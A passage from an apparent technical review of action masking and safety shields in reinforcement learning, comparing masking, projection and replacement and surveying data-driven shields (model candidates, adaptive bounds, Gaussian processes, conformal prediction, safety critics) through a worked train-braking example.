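The centred box is a plausible cause of masking's weak result with continuous PPO, but it can't be the only one. When PPO chose from a list, the software checked each action separately and needed no box, yet masking still did worse than random replacement, though the difference was small compared with the variation between results. With TD3, masking did best despite using the box.

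The later tests by Stolz and colleagues also suggest that the box only partly explains how masking performed in the original benchmark. Their more flexible masks did only about as well as replacement on the 2D quadrotor. They also changed the task. In the 2023 version, the agent chose the total thrust and a separate turning command, while in the 2024 version it chose two thrusts that together controlled both movements. They found that the 2024 version often had no usable box. The box therefore probably hindered masking less in the original benchmark than the later paper might suggest.

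How each method explores may also matter. When the agent proposes an unsafe action, random replacement picks one from anywhere in the safe set, while projection moves the action to the edge of that set. For the train at 38 m, projection changes any choice above 0.53 m/s² to 0.53. One second later, the train has no margin left, so full braking is its only safe action. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left very few safe actions.

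Another drawback of rescaling is that the same network output can produce different actions in different states. With the ray mask, an output of 1 makes the train accelerate at 1 m/s² at 50 m but at only 0.53 m/s² at 38 m. The agent may learn more slowly if it can't infer how much the mask has reduced its range. Krasowski and colleagues suggest investigating whether agents should receive this information.

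Replacement and projection execute a safe action when the agent proposes an unsafe one, and they can also subtract some reward to teach the agent to avoid such proposals. Adding this penalty worked best overall for both methods on the quadrotor. A masked agent can't learn from the penalty because it never proposes an unsafe action.

Other comparisons don't settle which method is best. In their review, Krasowski and colleagues mention a study of adaptive cruise control by Brosowsky and colleagues, in which agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In a driving study by Wang, a masked agent reached its goal less often than one using projection, possibly because the masked agent had only three actions to choose from.

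### Whether safety costs performance

A mask doesn't have to lower the final reward. Oh and colleagues proved that an agent trained with a safety filter can eventually match the best safe policy if the filter blocks only actions that could leave the largest invariant set. The centred box fails this condition because it also blocks safe actions, such as full braking at 38 m. The theorem also concerns eventual performance, whereas the quadrotor agents in the 2023 benchmark trained for only 200,000 steps.

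The best safe policy may get less reward than the best unsafe one. When Stolz and colleagues removed the walking robot's power limit, PPO without a mask scored 2,178, compared with 1,942 for the ray mask. The results varied so much between runs that this difference is weak evidence that the mask lowers reward. Only 0.05% of the unmasked robot's actions were within the power limit, so its policy would have been useless on a robot that had to obey the limit.

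### Checks during training and deployment

The designer should log what share of the action space the mask allows in each state. A low share can mean that the agent keeps getting close to danger or that the mask is too cautious. For the train with a centred interval, the log would show no allowed actions at 30 m, even though the safety function could verify 35% of the range. For a list of actions, counting how often the mask allows only one is also useful, because the policy learns nothing from those choices.

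The mask has to stay in place after training, but it is easy to leave out by accident. Stable-Baselines3 Contrib, a software library with a masked version of PPO, provides separate functions for evaluating masked agents, with a warning not to use the standard ones. Its masked PPO supports only discrete actions, so continuous actions require another implementation.

Testing the policy in simulation without its mask shows what the network has learned. For the train, the designer could start many runs at distances where the mask allows only braking and count how often the network accelerates. If the count is high, safety depends almost entirely on the mask, so the system needs a fallback that still works if the mask's software fails. A low count does not justify removing the mask, because simulated runs can miss unsafe behaviour, as they did with the second driving network of Prebet and colleagues.

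## Building masks when the dynamics are partly or wholly unknown

Engineers often lack a complete safety model. They may know the equations of motion for trains but not how strongly a particular train's brakes respond, or they may have recordings of a machine but no equations. The methods below use data to fill these gaps. Each still needs some knowledge from elsewhere, because engineers cannot tell from a record of safe behaviour which untried actions are dangerous.

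### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

An agent that has never seen a violation and assumes nothing about how states or actions resemble each other cannot tell whether an action it has never tried in its current state is safe. The action could be harmless in one world and fatal in another, even if the two worlds match in everything the agent has experienced so far. Any method that builds a mask from this experience produces the same mask in both worlds. A mask that allows the action lets the agent take a fatal action in the second world, while a mask that blocks it needlessly restricts the agent in the first.

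To be safe in both worlds, the mask has to block every untried action, so at the start it allows no actions. Even if someone chose the first actions for the agent, experience would add allowed actions very slowly. A train that has braked safely from 10 m/s at 200 m has tested braking only in that state, and it will hardly ever be at exactly that speed and distance again.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Learning to be Safe* that "learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states". Several methods avoid visiting these states on the real machine, but each requires another kind of knowledge.

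An engineer can assume that similar states behave similarly. Suppose the brakes delivered 1.9 m/s² at 10 m/s, and the engineer assumes that this rate changes by at most 0.02 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. Under that assumption, the brakes deliver at least 1.8 m/s² at 15 m/s. If the limit were 0.2, the guaranteed rate would be only 0.9 m/s². The engineer has to set the limit from what they know about brakes, because the measurement at 10 m/s doesn't rule out a sudden fade at a speed nobody has tested.

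A simulator lets the agent crash without harm. But its developers have already supplied equations of motion, and what the agent learns carries over only if these equations match the real machine. Recorded failures, such as data from car accidents, come from violations that others suffered. They help a new agent only if its machine and surroundings resemble those in the records, which is also an assumption.

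### Choosing among several candidate models

An engineer who can't say which model is right may still be able to list the possibilities. Fulton and Platzer, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2019, start with a finite set of models, each with its own safety proof and runtime monitors. At every step, the learning program does the following:

1. It removes every model whose model monitor rejects the last transition.
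2. It allows the actions that the controller monitors of all the remaining models permit.
3. The agent picks one of these actions and learns from the result.

Suppose the candidates for the train differ only in their braking rate.

| Braking rate in the model | Distance needed to accelerate at 10 m/s | Predicted speed after braking for 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 40.75 m | 8 m/s |
| 1.6 m/s² | 48.3 m | 8.4 m/s |
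| 1.2 m/s² | 60.9 m | 8.8 m/s |

At first, the train may accelerate only if it has at least 60.9 m of clear track, because the most pessimistic model requires it. All three models predict a speed of 11 m/s if the train accelerates, so accelerating doesn't help the program tell them apart. If the train brakes and its speed falls to 8.4 m/s, the program removes the first and third models. At this speed the train needs 36.5 m of clear track to accelerate, whereas the most pessimistic model would have required 45.7 m.

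An agent that only pursued reward might put off braking and keep the strict mask for longer than necessary. Fulton and Platzer therefore add a version that runs experiments. With a probability set by the designer, it chooses an action that is safe under all the remaining models but for which they predict different outcomes. Fulton and Platzer prove that this version eventually removes a wrong model with probability 1 if every state has a safe action that distinguishes that model from the correct one. Without such actions, some wrong models may remain, which makes the mask stricter but not unsafe.

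Under the safety theorem, the system never enters an unsafe state if one of the initial candidate models is accurate and, in every state, all remaining models permit at least one common action. A candidate is accurate if it has a valid safety proof and its equations cover every response of the real system to the actions it permits. The program never removes the accurate model, so the mask always includes that model's restrictions, even though nobody knows which candidate it is.

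If none of the candidates is accurate, the program may detect this too late. Suppose the real brakes deliver only 1 m/s². The mask allows a train travelling at 10 m/s, 61 m from the end point, to accelerate. One second later the train has 50.5 m left and needs 60.5 m to stop, so it is in a dead end before it first brakes.

If the real rate is instead 1.8 m/s², the speed after one second of braking is 8.2 m/s. This matches none of the three predictions, so the program removes every model. The listed algorithm then allows every action, because no remaining model rules any out. A designer can prevent this by switching to a fallback when the set is empty, and can make an empty set less likely by giving each candidate a range of braking rates instead of a single value.

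Fulton and Platzer propose producing candidate models through automatic changes that update a model's equations, controller and proof together. One adds a disturbance to the motion and adjusts the guards to allow for it. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. A third searches for linear equations that fit recorded data, then derives a safe controller and a proof for them. The theorem still depends on an expert's judgement of which changes are plausible.

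They tested the method on a simulated car following another car. The following car's acceleration differed from the command by an unknown factor, which stayed the same throughout an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, the agent had no crashes. An agent using their earlier single-model method, justified speculative control, crashed 204 times and earned far less reward. In a second simulation, a car first crossed a junction with another car and then had to avoid a pedestrian who might step onto a crossing. The program restored the full set of candidates for the second part, because what it had learned about the other car did not apply to the pedestrian.

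These experiments confirm that the method works when its main condition holds, since the candidates in the car-following test included the right kind of error. The researchers also translated the monitors into Python by hand and simulated the motion in discrete steps, so no proof covered the software itself.

### Known equations with unknown parameters

A quantity such as braking strength could have any value in a range, so a finite list describes it poorly. Feng and colleagues keep the range and narrow it as measurements come in. The expert proves the guard correct once, with symbols for the ends of the range, and the software replaces the symbols with the current numbers while the system runs.

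In their train example, a command to accelerate at u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where the response factor θ and the offset φ are unknown constants. The expert needs three bounds: θ_min and θ_max for the factor, and φ_max for the offset. The train may accelerate only if

x + vT + (θ_max·u + φ_max)T²/2 + (v + (θ_max·u + φ_max)T)²/(2(θ_min·B − φ_max)) ≤ e

This is the original train guard under the worst-case assumption that the train speeds up as much as the bounds allow during the cycle, then brakes as weakly as they allow. The table gives the result for a train at 10 m/s, with commands of 1 m/s² to accelerate and 2 m/s² to brake, and a cycle of one second.

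| What is known | Strongest acceleration | Weakest braking | Distance covered in the cycle | Braking distance | Distance required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ from 0.8 to 1.2, φ up to 0.1 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 10.65 m | 42.56 m | 53.2 m |
| θ from 0.95 to 1.05, φ up to 0.02 m/s² | 1.07 m/s² | 1.88 m/s² | 10.54 m | 32.59 m | 43.1 m |
| θ = 1, φ = 0 | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 10.5 m | 30.25 m | 40.75 m |

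The train must brake at 50 m under the first set of bounds but may accelerate there under the second. The guard in the paper uses θ_max for every command, but the worst case for gentle braking is θ_min, which makes the train slow down less than intended. A designer who allows partial braking should check both θ_min and θ_max.

The expert must prove that tighter bounds never shrink the invariant set. Otherwise, a measurement could leave a state that the shield had classified as safe with no safe action. The train meets this condition because better knowledge can only raise the guaranteed braking rate. The expert must also prove that the controller always has a permitted action and that each formula for updating a bound is sound.

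#### Narrowing the bounds with noisy measurements

Each measured acceleration contains a random error, and Feng and colleagues assume that the expert knows the distribution of this error. To estimate θ, the software subtracts one measurement from another taken under a different command, which cancels the offset φ. For commands of 1 and −2 m/s², the difference between the measured accelerations is 3θ plus noise.

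Suppose the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². One pair of measurements then estimates θ with a standard deviation of about 0.047. To keep the chance that θ exceeds the upper bound to one in a million, the bound must lie 4.75 standard deviations above the estimate, a margin of 0.22. That is no better than the bounds the train started with. Averaging 21 separate pairs reduces the margin to just under 0.05.

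Each update has a small chance of producing a false bound. The designer limits the total chance to ε, and each update uses part of it. Once ε is used up, the bounds stop changing and the shield keeps using the last ones. How to divide ε among updates is a question of performance, so the agent can learn it. Many small updates help a train on an irregular track with a good sensor, while fewer, larger ones are better on a smooth track with a noisy sensor.

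The software hides the measured values from the part of the agent that decides which measurements to use. If the agent could see the values, it could discard unfavourable readings and get a bound that looked tight but was false. For a similar reason, the software never uses the same observation in two control cycles.

Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe for the whole run with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The theorem requires that the initial bounds are true, that the system starts inside the invariant set, and that both the equations and the noise model are correct. If the expert's initial bounds included a response factor of zero, the guaranteed braking rate would not be positive and the proof would not cover a moving train. If the noise model omits a constant sensor error, such as readings that are always 0.05 m/s² too low, the error cancels for θ but makes the bound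 on φ too low, and further measurements do not correct that bound.

#### Unknown quantities that vary from place to place

The same method can handle an unknown function, such as the slope of the track. On a downhill stretch, gravity weakens the train's braking by an amount f(x) that depends on its position x. The expert supplies an upper limit F on f for the whole line and a limit k on how much f can change per metre.

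Suppose F is 0.5 m/s² and k is 0.002 m/s² per metre. With the global limit alone, a train at 10 m/s is guaranteed 1.5 m/s² of braking and needs 33.3 m to stop. If measurements show that gravity reduces braking by at most 0.1 m/s² at the train's current position, that reduction can grow by no more than 0.067 m/s² over those 33.3 m. The train is therefore guaranteed about 1.83 m/s² and needs only 27.3 m. Here k plays the same role as the smoothness limit on the brakes in the opening argument, and the expert has to supply it.

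#### The four case studies

Feng and colleagues compared agents with no shield, a shield with fixed bounds, and an adaptive shield. The shielded agents never crashed in training or testing. The table gives average returns after training and, for the unshielded agents, the average number of crashes during training.

| Task | Return: no shield | Return: fixed bounds | Return: adaptive shield | Training crashes: no shield |
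|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular track and good sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, smooth track and noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

In the bridge task, the robot's motion is known but the bridge's position is not. The robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. With fixed bounds, it failed because it could never establish where crossing was safe. In the aircraft task, the agent has to work out whether the other aircraft is following the collision avoidance system's instructions. Until it has evidence of this, it treats the other aircraft as an adversary and has to make larger manoeuvres.

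The adaptive shield recovered at least half of the return lost under the fixed bounds in every task. It added no more than 15% to the computing time during training because the proofs were finished beforehand. The risk budget was 10⁻³ for the first task and 10⁻⁷ per episode for the others. At 10⁻⁷ per episode, the combined risk over 4,000 episodes is at most 0.04%. The absence of crashes is consistent with this limit, but a few simulated training runs can't confirm such a small probability. The proof is stronger evidence, and it applies to these simulations because they follow the equations in the model.

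This shield replaces rejected actions with a fallback, but its controller monitor could also supply a mask.

### Learning the dynamics from recordings

When the dynamics are unknown, software can estimate them from recorded transitions. In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) do this with a neural network combined with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty for each prediction. They then divide the state space into cells and calculate how likely each action is to lead from one cell to another.

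The exact transition probabilities are unknown, so each gets a lower and an upper limit. These limits allow for errors in the learned model, random disturbances, and differences between states in the same cell. A model with these limits is called an interval Markov decision process. If an action has between a 1% and 8% probability of leading to a forbidden cell, a shield with a 5% threshold has to reject it, because the true probability could be 8%.

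The program removes actions until the probability of ever breaking the rule is below the threshold, even under the most dangerous policy that remains. This fixes a flaw in the probabilistic shields described earlier, which let an agent take the same permitted risk repeatedly. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, the program keeps the safest one but marks the state as having no guarantee.

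Reed and Lahijanian prove that the guarantee also holds for the real system. The proof needs a technical smoothness condition on the unknown dynamics, including a numerical limit on how irregular they can be. Disturbances must be bounded, because unbounded ones would eventually push the system out of any bounded region. The designer also has to supply the forbidden states and enough samples of every action, and the shield cannot protect the system while those samples are being collected.

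| | Two-variable system | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per action or operating mode | 1,000 | 125,000 |
| Time to build the cell model | about 16 minutes | 17 hours |
| Time to compute the shield | under 1 second | about 4.5 minutes |
| Rule | avoid obstacles at all times; in one version, also dry off before charging | stay safe for the next two steps |
| Simulated tests with the shield | no violations from a million starting points | no failures in 1,000 satellites over 10 orbits |

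The satellite had to keep its battery above 20% and its reaction wheels, which turn it, below a speed limit. Without the shield, every satellite failed well before completing ten orbits, usually because it ran out of power. These satellites chose their actions at random, so the test shows that the shield can protect a poor policy, but not how it would affect a trained one.

The two-step rule is a weak guarantee, because a satellite that can stay safe for two one-minute steps may still have no way to stay safe after that. When the researchers required safety at all times, the program found no safe action in any state. They think a likely reason is that the six variables they chose leave out relevant information, such as the direction in which the wheels are turning. Adding variables would help but would multiply the number of cells. Even for the two-step rule, the program could verify only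 59.6% of the cells.

All the satellite data came from a detailed simulator whose developers knew the dynamics, although the shielding software was not given them.

### Learning the dynamics while the agent runs

Collecting all the data before training may be impractical, and a grid takes a lot of computation for a machine with many state variables. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) avoid both problems by learning the dynamics during training and checking each action from the current state.

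The check resembles the one for reachable sets. The shield predicts where the system could be after the agent's action and after up to N further steps under a backup controller. Each prediction is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield allows the action if all the ellipsoids avoid the forbidden states and the system ends up in a known invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. For the train, the prediction would use a braking strength estimated from earlier stops.

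The chance of error at each step adds up over the run. With a limit of one in 100,000 per step, the total over 2,000 steps is at most 2%, so the guaranteed probability of safety is at least 98%. Keeping the same guarantee over a longer run requires a lower limit per step.

This guarantee requires the dynamics and the backup controller to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the state have limited effects. The learned model's error estimates must be accurate, and a normal distribution must describe the predicted states well enough. The designer must also supply the backup controller and its invariant set before training.

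The last requirement takes away much of the benefit of learning, because showing that a controller keeps a machine inside a set requires knowing how the machine moves, at least near that set. For a simulated hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli obtained the controller from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics. The learned model lets the agent leave the invariant set and return to it, but it doesn't supply the set.

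They tested the shield in ten simulated settings and compared it with four other methods. Two of these, MPS and DMPS, received the exact dynamics in environments without noise. The other two, CPO and PPO-Lag, limit violations only on average. At the end of training, the new shield had a measured safety probability of 100% in every setting. In seven of the ten, it matched or beat the highest average return among the methods that were always safe.

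| Setting | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS (exact dynamics) | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving out of a valley | 91.3, always safe | 81.2, always safe | 73.2, safe in 88% |
| Harder obstacle course | 22.9, always safe | 20.2, always safe | 34.2, never safe |
| Balancing a pole while moving at a set speed | 30.7, always safe | 65.1, always safe | 171.0, safe in 81% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000, always safe | 1,000, always safe | 624, never safe |

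The table omits temporary violations early in training, which the researchers attribute to the learned model's still inaccurate error estimates. The theorem doesn't exclude these violations, since it assumes accurate estimates. On a real machine, however, an untrained policy most needs protection during those early steps.

The result for the hopping robot is also weaker than it looks. The invariant set was too small to give the agent any freedom, so the shield intervened at every step. The backup controller kept the robot upright throughout, and the learned policy never acted.

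### Adapting to hidden changes

The dynamics of some machines keep changing after training, for instance when a robot picks up a load or moves onto a slippery floor. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) treats mass, friction and similar quantities as hidden parameters that the agent must infer from how the machine moves.

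Before training, they fit a set of neural networks called basis functions to recorded transitions. A weighted sum of these functions predicts the next state, and the software only has to find the weights that fit recent transitions. The train's acceleration, θu + φ, is also a weighted sum, of u and 1, with θ and φ as the weights. Finding a few weights takes little computation, so the software can repeat it while the robot is moving.

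When the robot gets close to a hazard, the shield does the following:

1. It samples several actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each.
2. It calculates a safety margin for each prediction, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and subtracts an allowance based on recent prediction errors.
3. It picks at random among the actions with the largest positive margins. If no margin is positive, it picks the action with the highest one.

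The allowance comes from conformal prediction, which sets it so that past errors would have exceeded it only a chosen fraction δ of the time. Kwon and colleagues used 2%. Their theorem limits the long-run share of steps that involve a violation to

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where ε̄ is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for situations with no safe action to choose. If the shield always finds a safe action, ε̄ is 0 and violations can occur in up to 2% of steps, or 20 steps in an episode of 1,000. If ε̄ is 0.1, the limit rises to 11.8%. If it is 1, the limit is 100% and the theorem guarantees nothing.

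The theorem provides no way to calculate ε̄ in advance. The shield usually checks only one or two steps ahead, so it may let a machine with momentum enter a state where no action can keep it safe, unless the safety margin includes the braking distance.

The researchers tested the shield on simulated robots that had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles. They trained with hidden parameters between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested with values outside that range (0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5) and with more obstacles. Combined with a training objective that discourages unsafe actions, the shield balanced reward and safety better than the six comparison methods, although those methods received the true hidden parameters. Violations became less frequent but still occurred. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run than with the same base algorithm alone, and the shield was active in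 about 7% to 29% of steps.

The basis functions came from data that an already trained policy had collected over 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. A new kind of robot would have no such data. Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence if the recorded data don't cover extreme conditions, and recommend using the shield as one of several layers of protection.

### Learning the mask itself

A program can also learn which actions are likely to cause failures without modeling the dynamics. It can use a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a later failure. Srinivasan and colleagues proposed one in 2020 that learns from a single signal, which is 1 if the current state is a failure and 0 otherwise. This signal is often easy to provide, because detecting that a robot has fallen is simpler than describing every movement that will make it fall.

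The critic's estimate Q(s, a) is 1 in a failure state. In any other state, it moves towards γ·Q(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the agent takes there. The mask blocks every action whose estimate exceeds a threshold.

Discounting makes distant failures look less serious. A train travelling at 10 m/s that brakes 20 m from the end point will pass it in the third second. With γ = 0.8, a perfect critic would give braking a value of 0.8³, or about 0.51, even though failure is certain. If the failure were eleven steps away, the value would be about 0.09, and a mask with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the action. To choose γ and the threshold, a designer therefore needs some idea of how long the machine can spend in a dead end before it fails.

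The critic's estimates also depend on which policy produced its training data. If an untrained policy follows a careful action with reckless ones and fails, the critic may rate the careful action as unsafe. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on runs in which the mask was already restricting the agent, so it estimates what happens if the agent continues to act under the mask.

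Learning has two phases. In the first, the agent practises where failures are acceptable, such as in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot. It explores widely because the critic needs examples of failures. In the second, the agent learns a new task with the critic's mask in place. The researchers tested this on simulated navigation, a four-legged walking robot and a robot hand that handles objects. Compared with earlier methods, their agents had far fewer failures in the second phase and learned faster.

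The method did not eliminate failures, and it offers no proof comparable to a controller monitor's. The critic is a neural network that can be wrong, especially about states that were rare in the first phase. If the real robot is heavier than the one in the practice environment, an action with a low estimated risk may still make it fall.

Other methods learn masks from signals that are safer to collect. Zabounidis and colleagues train a validity predictor on the output of a correct mask, so the agent doesn't have to commit violations while that mask is active, but somebody must already have built the mask. A program could also learn an action's preconditions, the facts that must be true for the action to work, by recording when the action succeeds and when nothing happens. In a game, a failed attempt to open a distant door does no harm and provides a useful example. The train provides no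 such example, because a command to accelerate works 30 m from the end point just as it does at 300 m.
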